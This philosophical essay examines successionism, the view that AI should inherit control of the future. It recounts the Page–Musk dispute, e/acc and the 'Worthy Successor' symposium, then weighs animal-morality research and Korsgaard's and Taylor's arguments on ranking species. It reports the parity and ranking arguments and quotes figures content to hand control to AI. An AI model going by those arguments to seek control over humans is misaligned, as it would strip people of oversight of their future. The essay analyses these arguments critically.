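# Are Human Values Better Than Those of Other Species, and Should Machines Inherit Control?

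## What is being asked, and who is asking it?

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) should, or may rightly, replace humanity in controlling the long-run future. Successionists usually expect machines to overtake humans in intelligence much as humans overtook the other apes, and many regard resistance as prejudice in favour of one's own species. Older philosophical questions about animals underlie the view: whether one species can have better values than another, whether a more able creature matters more, and whether people may put humans first.

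### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-known dispute over successionism was a private one between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. By several accounts, Page called Musk a "speciesist" for wanting humans to stay in control of AI. Critics use the word for people who discount the interests of animals.

Musk is the main source for this story. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he recalled talking about AI safety while staying at Page's house, being called a speciesist "for being pro-human", and asking Page what team he was on. He repeated the story in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI laboratory he had helped to found. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he said the insult came in 2015 and that OpenAI existed because of it. He had a stake in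 that version because the suit depended on what OpenAI was founded to do.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a guest at a party in Napa Valley on July 18, 2015, supports Musk's account on the main point. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a long debate there between Musk and Page, with a growing circle of listeners, in which Page more than once accused Musk of being "specieist". Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, whose interviewees included two of the guests, also date the debate to July 2015. But Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party. The date matters because a quarrel in 2013 would have led to Musk's attempt to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind, while one in 2015 would have led to OpenAI. The later date seems safer because it has a named eyewitness, though the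 two friends argued about AI for years and may well have had the same quarrel twice.

The accounts also differ on what ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues quote Musk calling the insult "the last straw", but Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, quotes him saying that Page broke with him over the hiring of Google scientist Ilya Sutskever for OpenAI. In all of these accounts, Page's side comes from other people.

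The accounts also disagree about what Page meant, which matters more for the philosophy. In Tegmark's version, a specieist treats some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. In Isaacson's, a specieist is biased towards their own species. A person could put humans first without caring about silicon or carbon. The accounts also give Page different reasons. In Isaacson's, he asks why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable as in a human. In the account by Metz and colleagues, he predicts that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win. Successionists still use both the first argument, which claims equality, and the second, which claims superiority.

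### Three questions and the words for them

The quarrel mixed three questions. Musk was asking whose values are better when, in Tegmark's account, he pressed Page on why digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page's remark about machine consciousness concerns whose interests count more. Musk raised the question of who should decide when, according to Isaacson, he told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that Page should not control the future of AI. That objection could hold even if Page's values were excellent, and it does not depend on how much Page matters.

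In ordinary life, having good values or interests that matter often doesn't give someone the right to decide. Most people think a newborn's interests count as much as an adult's, but nobody gives newborns the authority to make decisions. Similarly, a neighbour may have better values than the mayor but no claim to the mayor's office.

Keeping the questions apart takes some vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | An example from animals | An example from machines |
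|---|---|---|---|
| Values | What a creature aims at, cares about or holds to be right, as distinct from what is in fact good | A chimpanzee that risks injury to defend an ally cares about the ally, whether or not the fight is a good one. | A trading program that pursues profit has an aim, and so has values in the thinnest sense, even if it cares about nothing. |
| Moral standing | The position of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake | A dog has moral standing if its pain matters even when no human minds. | An AI system would have moral standing if deleting it could be bad for the system itself and not only for its users. |
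| Moral worth | How much a being, or its interests, counts morally compared with others | Someone who would save a child before a dog, while granting that the dog matters, gives the child greater moral worth. | Someone who thinks one superintelligent mind matters more than a city of people gives the machine greater moral worth. |
| Moral agent | A being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility | A wolf that kills a sheep does no wrong, because wolves cannot weigh moral reasons. | An AI system that refused an order because it understood the order to be cruel would be acting as a moral agent. |
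| Moral patient | A being that others can wrong, whether or not it is a moral agent | A farmer who beats a sheep wrongs it, although the sheep has no duties to him. | If a machine could suffer, its owner could wrong it, however little it understood of morality. |
| Speciesism | Giving more weight to the interests of one species simply because of the species | A person who minds a human's pain and ignores an equal pain in a pig, for no reason except the species, is a speciesist. | A person who ignores an equal pain in a machine simply because the machine is not human does the same. |
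| Capability | The power to understand the world and bring about chosen results | A crow that bends a wire to hook food out of a tube shows capability. | An AI system that turns a short request into working software shows capability, whatever it is for. |
| Control | The power to make the decisions that settle the long-run future, including the power to reverse them | Humans decide whether mountain gorillas keep their forests, and the gorillas do not. | An AI system that managed an economy would lack control as long as people could take the economy back. |

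Of these, control is the word most often used loosely. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of losing control to AI rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because AI might disrupt human affairs until nobody's plans work. Successionists specifically want control transferred to machines. The nearest match in the literature that Chin and colleagues survey is what the philosopher Adam Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Delegation can look like a transfer of control, but it differs in being reversible. A government that lets software run the power grid has handed over control only if it can no longer reverse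 that decision.

### The parity argument and the ranking argument

People discussing AI often leave morally important premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning in interviews with scientists and technologists on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises and 39.7% of their definitions implicit, compared with roughly 9% of their factual claims. Human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, the case for transferring control to machines depends heavily on values and definitions, so it is worth writing out in full.

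Successionists and their sympathisers draw on two lines of reasoning. What follows are reconstructions, and a defender might word a premise differently.

The parity argument:

1. No species has better values than any other. Human values are no better than a chimpanzee's, and they are no better than a machine's.
2. Humans have a ground for keeping control from machines only if human values are better than the machines' values.
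3. Therefore humans have no ground for keeping control from machines.

The ranking argument:

1. Humans rank above chimpanzees, and for that reason humans rightly have control over the future that the two species share.
2. What puts humans above chimpanzees is a quality that comes in degrees, such as intelligence or the richness of their experience.
3. Future machines will have more of that quality than humans have.
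4. Whoever has the most of that quality should have control.
5. Therefore future machines should have control.

The parity argument starts from the claim that human and chimpanzee values are equally good, and the ranking argument from the claim that human values are better. Both end with humans giving way to machines, but the ranking argument has the stronger conclusion, that humans should hand over control. The parity argument only removes their reason for refusing. It gives no reason to prefer the machines, because its first premise implies that their values are no better than anyone else's.

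Using both the parity argument and the ranking argument can be consistent. Someone could think that a chimpanzee's values are as good as a human's and still rank humans higher for their intelligence. But the arguments contradict each other if the ranking is based on having better values, because the parity argument denies that any species has better values.

The two arguments are also awkward for critics, because an objection to one can support the other. Many people will answer the claim that human values are no better than a chimpanzee's by saying that they are better, since humans can care about strangers and question their own aims. That goes a long way towards granting the first premise of the ranking argument. The same people may answer the claim that machines will outrank humans by saying that no creature outranks another, which moves them towards the parity argument. A critic who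 wants to resist both does better to attack the step from rank to control, which is premise 2 of the parity argument and premise 4 of the ranking argument, or to show that the comparison with chimpanzees does not carry over to machines.

### From Butler to the "Worthy Successor" symposium

The comparison between future humans and present-day animals predates computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than plants or animals ever had, and he suggested that humans were making their own successors. In time, he wrote, people would stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. He expected people to live quite comfortably under this arrangement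 because the machines would need their services, and he credited machines with more self-control than humans have. Yet he called for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to say how seriously he meant any of this, but the letter shows that a person can accept a modern successionist's forecast, and much of the praise for machines, and still oppose giving them control.

Later writers welcomed what Butler wanted to prevent. Tegmark calls their position "digital utopianism", the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Tegmark also heard Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method of training software through rewards), defend it at a conference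 in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Sutton has continued to defend a transfer of control. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter.

The essay's author, David A. Price, coined the phrase "cheerful apocalyptics" for people who take this prospect calmly. Retellings can wrongly suggest that they want human extinction, rather than tolerate it for the sake of something else. Landymore's article is headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but its text describes people who are "pretty okay" with that outcome.

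Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, emerged as a movement in 2022. Sigal Samuel describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Samuel also cites a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". The post is weak evidence that Altman agrees with e/acc, since he could have been boasting only about speed.

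In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, perhaps the most explicit gathering of successionists so far. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Samuel attended on the condition of naming only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff from think tanks that work on US government AI policy. Faggella told them that humanity might not be the best carrier of consciousness, and they applauded loudly. One guest, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

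Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view". The symposium is weak evidence for that, because people can attend without sharing its premise, as Carson did, and Faggella's own reply suggests that most of the country agrees with Carson. A better reason to take successionists seriously is who they are. In an interview that Qureshi summarised in 2026, Jasmine Sun, who studies the AI industry through what she calls an anthropological lens, points out that very few people have the skills to build the most advanced systems. Their personal beliefs may therefore strongly influence decisions that affect everyone. She also finds it hard to see how safety policy can advance while prominent figures disagree about whether humans should stay in control.

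### Successionists and transhumanists

Successionists often mix with transhumanists, and outsiders confuse the two. Transhumanists want to change humans. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* lists their hopes for new senses, faster and deeper minds, and bodies that people can redesign. It quotes a 2006 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks the reader to imagine being 170 years old and feeling stronger than ever. The reader is still alive in that future, while successionists imagine other beings taking over, who need not include anyone alive today.

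Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, thinks the difference between transhumanists and posthumanists matters less than it seems. By posthumanists she means people who look forward to a world without human consciousness. She calls the two camps opposites that meet at the extremes, since both treat present-day humanity as something to leave behind. That seems a fair description of their shared mood, but the camps can disagree about control. An enhanced human could still make the big decisions, which a successionist would hand over.

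Proposals to merge humans with AI are hard to classify. According to Metz and colleagues, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines. So does Musk, who has described the aim of his brain-chip company Neuralink as a symbiosis of humans and AI. At drinks after the symposium, a biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how best to merge with people, who should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct both its own evolution and theirs. Only a select group of humans would survive. That plan sounds transhumanist because some humans survive in altered form, but the AI would make the decisions once people gave up control. A researcher from a large AI company saw no need for a merger. He was content for humans to die out because he thought the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which had learned from human writing.

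## Do other animals have values, and how do they compare with ours?

The parity argument and the ranking argument both start from a comparison with chimpanzees, so it matters what chimpanzees and other animals value. They clearly have values in the most basic sense, since a chimpanzee wants food, rank and safety. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether animals also care about each other for the others' sake, and whether they consider anything right or wrong.

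### De Waal's building blocks and Korsgaard's reply

The primatologist Frans de Waal and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard debated this in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), which grew out of de Waal's 2003 Princeton lectures. De Waal argues against what he calls veneer theory, the idea that morality is a thin layer of culture over a selfish nature. In the published lecture, *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2005), he traces the idea to the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley and objects that it doesn't explain what could have moved naturally selfish humans to become anything else.

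De Waal prefers Darwin's view that morality grew out of social instincts, and he looks for its building blocks in other primates. One is empathy, which he thinks comes in layers. The core layer is emotional contagion, in which one animal automatically catches another's distress. Apes also have some grasp of what is wrong and what would help, as when a chimpanzee mother reaches out to get her screaming son down from a tree. Monkeys seem to have less of this. At a park in Japan, wardens keep first-time macaque mothers out of the hot springs because the mothers tend to go underwater without attending to their infants and accidentally drown them.

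Another building block is reciprocity. De Waal's team recorded which chimpanzees groomed each other in the morning, gave the group bundles of leafy branches around noon, and logged nearly 7,000 interactions over the food. Adults shared more with chimpanzees that had groomed them earlier but not with everyone else, so a good mood can't explain the result. De Waal suggests something like gratitude as the explanation.

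De Waal does not go so far as to call apes moral. Fitzpatrick's *Animal Morality* quotes him as saying that humans explicitly teach that the community takes precedence over individual interests, "which is why we have moral systems and they do not". He thinks war helped bring this about, because as communities grew and fought deadlier conflicts, they needed more cohesion and so more general rules.

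Korsgaard can accept that apes are kind to each other while denying that their kindness is an early stage of morality. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) says that biologists have neglected what she calls normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to act by the thought that one ought to. Affection might lead an ape to share its food, but a person who feels the same affection can ask whether it is a good reason to share. Korsgaard (2022) adds in *Precis of Fellow Creatures* that humans can then change their conduct based on the answer, and that they come to judge themselves as well as their acts. She considers this a difference in kind, so in her view greater generosity would not make an ape a moral agent.

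Korsgaard's test measures a capacity that people can use badly. A person exercises normative self-government when they think hard about whether to betray a friend and then do it, but not when they help someone on impulse. Korsgaard may therefore be right about what sets humans apart without having shown that humans behave better than apes.

Fitzpatrick suspects that much of the dispute is about the word "morality". The two sides mostly accept the same observations but draw the boundary of morality in different places. He also distinguishes having a morality from having a correct one. A neo-Nazi has a morality in the descriptive sense because he holds beliefs about right and wrong, even though they are false. Fitzpatrick seems right about the word. But if Korsgaard is right about the psychology, only humans can give up an aim because they have judged it to be bad, and that is a difference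 between human and chimpanzee values however we define morality.

### Rowlands's middle position

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks animals can act for moral reasons without being able to reflect on them. In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review of Rowlands's 2012 book of the same name, Pierce explains that Rowlands places moral subjects between moral patients and moral agents. Moral subjects act on emotions such as compassion but are not responsible for doing so.

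Rowlands's main example, as Fitzpatrick describes it, is a man called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin feels compassion when others suffer and acts to relieve their suffering, but he can't examine the feeling or ask whether it is the right one to have. Rowlands argues that the compassion still gives him a moral reason to act, because suffering causes it and it moves him to end the suffering, whether or not he knows this. If so, an animal with the same kind of emotion can also have a moral reason to act.

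In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, the philosopher Tom Sorell disagrees with Rowlands. He accepts that a being can be moral without being able to describe its conduct in moral terms, but he requires that its behaviour result from reasons of a certain kind. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* raises a different problem. People usually hold each other responsible for what they do for moral reasons, so if animals act for such reasons, Rowlands has to explain why nobody should praise or blame them. The distinctions he would need might leave "acting for a moral reason" with little meaning.

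Small children are a partial answer to this worry. A two-year-old who brings her crying brother a toy seems to act out of concern for him, yet few people would hold her fully responsible for what she does. Whether animals have such concern is an empirical question that is hard to settle by watching them. In a well-known 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than press a lever that gave them food but also gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey, but as Fitzpatrick notes, they may just have disliked what happened when they pressed the lever.

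### Do chimpanzees bargain fairly?

Economists study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a reward. The other, the responder, can accept the offer or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. People often turn down low offers, although a responder who cared only about the reward would accept any offer above zero.

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are rational maximizers in an ultimatum game*, tested eleven chimpanzees on a version of the game. Bownds (2007), in *In an Ultimatum Game, Chimps, but not humans, are rational maximizers*, reproduces their description of the apparatus, which had two sliding trays with a dish for each animal. The proposer pulled a rope to bring one tray halfway. The responder could then pull a rod to bring it within reach of both, or do nothing, in which case neither ate. One tray always held eight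 raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The other varied, and in the most telling condition it held five for each.

Proposers mostly chose the eight-two tray over the equal one. Responders hardly ever refused the eight-two offer, even when the proposer had passed up an equal split, and they refused in large numbers only when offered nothing. Human responders care much more about what the proposer could have offered instead.

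Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*, challenged this with a simpler design. The chooser picked one of two tokens, one that rewarded both players equally and one that gave the chooser more. In one condition the partner had to take the token and trade it in, and in the other the partner was passive. According to The Emory Wheel's *Study Explores Fairness in Chimps*, the team tested six adult chimpanzees, who played for food, and 20 children, who played for stickers. Both chimpanzees and children preferred the equal token when they needed the partner and the selfish one when they didn't. Proctor and colleagues concluded that the human sense of fairness has a long evolutionary history.

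Critics pointed out that no partner ever refused an offer. The game tests fairness through refusals, and in that respect these chimpanzees behaved just like the ones in 2007. The human comparison was also a problem, because shifting from fair to selfish offers when the partner is powerless is typical of Western students, while older adults often offer about the same either way. Proctor's team replied that the apes in the earlier experiments hardly had to interact, whereas in theirs one had to take the token from the other. That could explain why the choosers acted differently, but it isn't evidence that their partners minded an unfair offer. Six animals is also a small sample for a claim about the species.

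Later experiments suggest that chimpanzees bargain well. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) gave responders an alternative, so they could refuse an offer and still get something. Responders then turned down unequal offers, and proposers made fairer ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) had two proposers compete for one responder, and the chimpanzees raised their offers over the trials. Humans bargain in these ways too. The clearest remaining difference is that humans will accept a loss to punish an unfair offer, even when they have nothing to gain by it.

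### Do they choose to benefit a partner?

A simpler test is whether a chimpanzee will help another at no loss to itself. Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, let 18 chimpanzees choose between an option that fed only themselves and one that gave them the same food and also fed a neighbour. The chimpanzees chose the generous option no more often when a neighbour was present than when the other enclosure was empty.

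Horner, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees*, got the opposite result from seven female chimpanzees, each tested with three familiar partners. The females exchanged tokens of two colours, one that brought food for both animals and one that brought food only for the chooser. All seven favoured the colour that fed both. Partners who begged or made a fuss got food less often than those who waited calmly, so the choosers weren't simply giving in to pressure.

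The review *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* classes Silk's experiment as a bar-pull test and Horner's as a token exchange. The method may matter a good deal. In a bar-pull test, the visible food may hold all of a chimpanzee's attention and make it seem less generous than it is. The test can also make chimpanzees seem more generous than they are, as *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* found. Chimpanzees in that study very slightly preferred the generous option, but the preference disappeared in a control that removed the difference in the amount of food at the two locations. They had been drawn to the larger pile and seemed indifferent to who ate it.

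In other experiments, chimpanzees have been more generous. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees*, mothers and their offspring could choose to feed only themselves, only the other, or both, and they chose both on 79% of trials. Without the shared option, they preferred to feed themselves. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review, describes chimpanzees who could pull out a peg to send another chimpanzee a reward, and who did so more often when the other was present and asking for it.

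The comparison also depends on the age of the humans. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment that gave similar choices to several groups. Five-year-old children showed no preference for helping. Seven-year-olds and chimpanzees helped in some conditions, and helped more after others had been generous to them. Only human adults helped unconditionally.

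The evidence suggests that chimpanzees sometimes help a companion when they lose nothing by it and the companion's need is obvious. They help less when it means giving up food. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small groups of captive animals, and the researchers chose tasks that might hide generosity as easily as reveal it.

### Unequal pay for capuchins

The most famous experiment on animal fairness involved capuchin monkeys. Sarah Brosnan and de Waal taught them to trade a token for food, tested them under four conditions, and published the results in 2003. Before each of its 25 exchanges in a session, a monkey watched a group mate make one. The usual reward was a piece of cucumber, which the monkeys like, though they much prefer grapes.

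| Condition | What the monkey saw | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Equity test | The partner got cucumber for a token. | To set a baseline |
| Inequity test | The partner got a grape for a token. | To see how the monkey reacts to unequal pay |
| Effort control | The partner got a grape for doing nothing. | To see whether the partner's effort matters |
| Food control | Grapes lay in view and no monkey got them. | To rule out a reaction to the mere sight of better food |

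De Waal reports that the monkeys refused far more often when a partner got a grape, and more often still when the partner got it for free. Some threw the token or the cucumber away. In the food control, refusals fell as testing went on, which he takes as a sign that the monkeys were reacting to the partner getting the grape and not just to the grape itself.

Even if this is right, he doesn't claim it shows much. A monkey with a full sense of fairness would share when it got more than the others, and the monkeys that got more didn't. They had expectations about how others should treat them but, as far as anyone could tell, not about how others should treat each other.

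The result has held up poorly. Roma, Silberberg and colleagues (2006), in *Capuchin monkeys, inequity aversion, and the frustration effect*, argued that monkeys refuse cucumber because they have had grapes before and expect them again. Other laboratories also failed to find an effect of the partner's reward. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled the original data from 23 experiments of this type on 18 species. Overall, a partner's better reward did not make the animals more likely to refuse food. The capuchin result is therefore no longer good evidence that monkeys object to injustice. This doesn't rule out a sense of fairness in some species, since refusing food may be a bad way to test for one.

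### Killing their own kind

Chimpanzees kill each other, and researchers argued for decades about whether people caused this by feeding the animals or destroying their forests. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues gathered five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities for *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014). They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers saw 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. Males made up 92% of the attackers. About two-thirds of the killings were attacks on another community, usually by a group that heavily outnumbered the victim. The amount of human disturbance didn't predict where the killings happened.

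Researchers found one suspected killing among bonobos. They had watched bonobos for about 92 community-years, compared with 426 for chimpanzees. But at the chimpanzees' rate, there would still have been around 33 killings in that time, so the difference between the species is probably real.

More recent work makes bonobos seem less gentle without closing that gap. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed individual males and found that bonobos were aggressive towards other males almost three times as often as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees were more aggressive towards females and more often attacked together, which is how they do most of their killing. Bonobo groups can be friendly with each other. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, describe two groups in the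 Congo whose members groomed and shared food with members of the other group, including unrelated ones.

Chimpanzees can benefit from killing their neighbours. At Ngogo in Uganda, males killed at least 21 members of neighbouring groups over about ten years, and their community then took over part of the neighbours' land. Wood, Watts and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Ngogo females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after, and far more of the later infants survived. The community later split in two, and males from one half killed a former companion from the other. Humans have also fought wars for land, but they have condemned such wars too, and there is no sign that any chimpanzee at Ngogo disapproved of the killing.

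In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) estimated what share of deaths were caused by members of the same species in 1,024 kinds of mammal and some 600 human populations. The share was about 0.3% for mammals as a whole. They predicted about 2% for humans from our place on the family tree, since primates are a violent branch. The actual human share rose well above 2% in some historical periods and has dropped below it in many modern states. Estimates based on old skeletons and chronicles are uncertain, but such large swings suggest that institutions can change how often people kill each other, whatever tendency they inherited.

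### The human record

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded roughly 160,000 deaths in armed conflict in 2024. Homicide kills more people than war in most years, and the United Nations put the total at about 458,000 for 2021. Together these come to about 1% of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, half of what Gómez and colleagues would predict for a primate like us. The figures leave out people who die of hunger and disease because of a war.

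People also help others they will never meet again. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Index* (2024) estimates from surveys that 4.3 billion people, or 73% of adults, had recently given money, volunteered or helped a stranger. Respondents may exaggerate their kindness, but tens of millions of people give blood every year without knowing who will receive it, and researchers have found nothing comparable in apes.

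Humans are also the only animals that make laws to protect other species. An international convention restricts trade in more than 40,000 species of animals and plants. The United States has had an Endangered Species Act since 1973. An article in the European Union's treaties has described animals as sentient beings since 2009, but it also makes allowance for religious rites and cultural traditions.

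What people do to animals counts against this, and no other species has done anything on the same scale. In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard lists the reasons people kill animals or cause them pain, including food, useful products, experiments, pest control and sport. Farmers and slaughterhouses kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person alive, and most of them are chickens. Fish deaths are harder to count, but Mood and Brooke (2024) estimate that fishing fleets catch between one and two trillion wild fish a year.

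The philosopher Paola Cavalieri doubts that the human achievements count in our favor. In *Primates and Philosophers*, Philip Kitcher had cited the growth of large societies, in which strangers could trade and cooperate, as a sign of what human morality made possible. Cavalieri (2007), in *A Critical Notice on a Book on Primates and Philosophers*, answers that ants and termites built large societies first. She adds that human ones brought slavery, rigid hierarchy and mass war, and she thinks the small bands that came before them were morally better. She may be idealizing those bands, since Gómez and colleagues found plenty of violence among early humans. But Kitcher's example shows that cooperation can serve terrible ends as easily as good ones.

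### Reading the comparison

We can use this evidence to compare how much different species do what humans admire or condemn. Humans are far more willing than chimpanzees to help strangers and to give something up to punish unfairness. Bonobos do better than humans at not killing each other, which they almost never do. If causing animals to suffer is bad, humans have by far the worst record of any species.

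Some of these differences come from capability rather than values. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys and sometimes eat them alive. They have no slaughterhouses because they can't build them, and nobody knows of a chimpanzee that spared a monkey on principle. Humans do more harm partly because they can do more of everything. Chimpanzees also can't send help to a distant famine, so their failure to do so isn't evidence of how much they care. A fair comparison of values would look at what each species does with the choices open to it, which most of the available figures don't measure.

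The evidence also can't show that the human standard is the right one. Scientists test animals for fairness and generosity because humans value those traits. De Waal (2014) thinks facts about human nature can't be completely separated from claims about how people ought to behave, and he reads David Hume as urging caution in moving from one to the other, not forbidding it. Comparisons between species especially need that caution. Humans share more than chimpanzees do, but this makes human values better only if sharing is good, and no experiment on chimpanzees could establish that. Whether any standard could be neutral between the two species is a philosophical question.

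## Can the values of one species be better than those of another?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argues that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. But that conscience might differ from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he writes, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

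Darwin explains conscience as a conflict between instincts. Hunger is strong while it lasts but soon fades to a faint memory, whereas the social instincts are always present. An animal that can look back on its actions will therefore feel uneasy when it has followed a passing impulse over a lasting one, and will come to think that it ought to have acted differently. In bees, the lasting instinct might favour killing, so a worker who spared her brother out of a moment's fondness would feel guilty.

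Two of Darwin's contemporaries objected, and he answered them in a later edition. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was sure that a superior bee would want a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, because he believed many human societies had limited their populations by killing baby girls. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that virtue would not survive if everyone accepted his theory. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's faith in virtue was so weak.

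Everyone can agree that the bees would be wrong by ordinary human standards. Sidgwick also assumed that a wiser bee would get closer to the truth about how to treat a brother, but philosophers disagree about whether such a truth exists.

### Korsgaard on tethered value

Christine Korsgaard thinks it makes almost no sense to rank one species above another. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she argues that all value is tethered, meaning that anything good must be good for some creature and anything important must be important to some creature. Someone who claims humans are more important than squirrels therefore has to say to whom. Humans may be more important to other humans, but a squirrel is more important to itself, and there is no further point of view from which humans simply matter more.

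This view rests on a theory of how value came into the world. Sharpening is good for a knife in the sense that it helps the knife cut, but the knife has no point of view from which being blunt is bad. Rain is good for a plant in the same limited sense. Animals are different because they stay alive by finding some things attractive and others frightening or painful. What helps an animal survive becomes something it wants, and so something that matters to it.

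An obvious objection is that natural selection has no purposes, so animals have no function that things could help or hinder. Most animals' bodies also age and die without any outside cause, which is odd if their function is to keep themselves going. Korsgaard replies that the function exists from the animal's point of view. An animal with a conscious self identifies with that self, so what keeps the self going is good for the animal, even if ageing and death would be better for its species or its genes.

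Tethered value need not be relative. Korsgaard thinks something can be good absolutely if it is good from every point of view. To show that humans matter more than other animals, one would therefore have to show that human good matters more even from the animals' point of view. She thinks only an old religious picture, in which the whole world strives towards human good, could make this plausible.

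Korsgaard also denies that being moral makes humans superior. She argues that moral standards do not apply to animals, so animals cannot fall short of them. Similarly, she thinks art and science make human lives better because humans can appreciate them, but a dog's life is no worse without them.

Darwin's bees are a harder case because they can reflect on what they do, and Korsgaard's argument seems to condemn them. The reviewer who covered *Fellow Creatures*, her 2018 book, for *Mind* (2020) sets it out in steps, which come roughly to this:

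1. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as good absolutely, and so as something that others should respect.
2. Their only ground for doing so is that they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
3. Other animals are creatures of this kind too.
4. Therefore people must also treat what is good for other animals as good absolutely.

A bee who could reason would have to extend this to her brothers, and she would be wrong to kill them just because the hive expected it.

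The reviewer mainly doubts the second step, because if someone asks why a thing's being good for me gives everyone a reason to respect it, Korsgaard can only repeat that it is good for me. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (2023), finds a gap in the move from people to animals. People might value their own freedom from pain only because it is the freedom of a rational being. Korsgaard thinks nobody could honestly say this, since people about to lose their rationality would still care whether they were going to be tortured afterwards. Kahn answers that when he asks his students whether they should fear torture after a complete memory wipe, only a handful say yes.

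Korsgaard's argument requires that no one can sincerely hold the other view, but it seems that someone can. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a class of philosophy students and concerns losing your memory rather than your reason. Kahn's gap also wouldn't justify how the bees treat their brothers, who could presumably reason too.

A reviewer of *Fellow Creatures* in the journal *Philosophy* raises a stranger problem by comparing our world with one that contains only a single blob-fish. Each world is better for its own inhabitants, so Korsgaard can't call ours better, and she accepts this. Sebo, in a third review of the book, argues that tethered goods can still be added up. Even if nothing is good unless someone values it, people could value the total amount of pleasure in the world, and so prefer our world to the blob-fish's. Being unable to call our world better is a weakness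 of Korsgaard's view, but it concerns only how worlds compare. She could still be right that a reasoning bee's values are mistaken.

### Taylor on human standards

The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor attacks claims of human superiority in *Respect for Nature* (1986) by questioning the standards behind them. Humans who call themselves superior usually point to their reason or creativity. Taylor asks why they don't point to speed or eyesight, in which cheetahs and eagles surpass them. He thinks reason is worth more than speed to the kind of life humans lead, but a cheetah needs to run fast and would gain nothing from algebra. Judging cheetahs by human strengths therefore assumes from the start that human good is the right standard.

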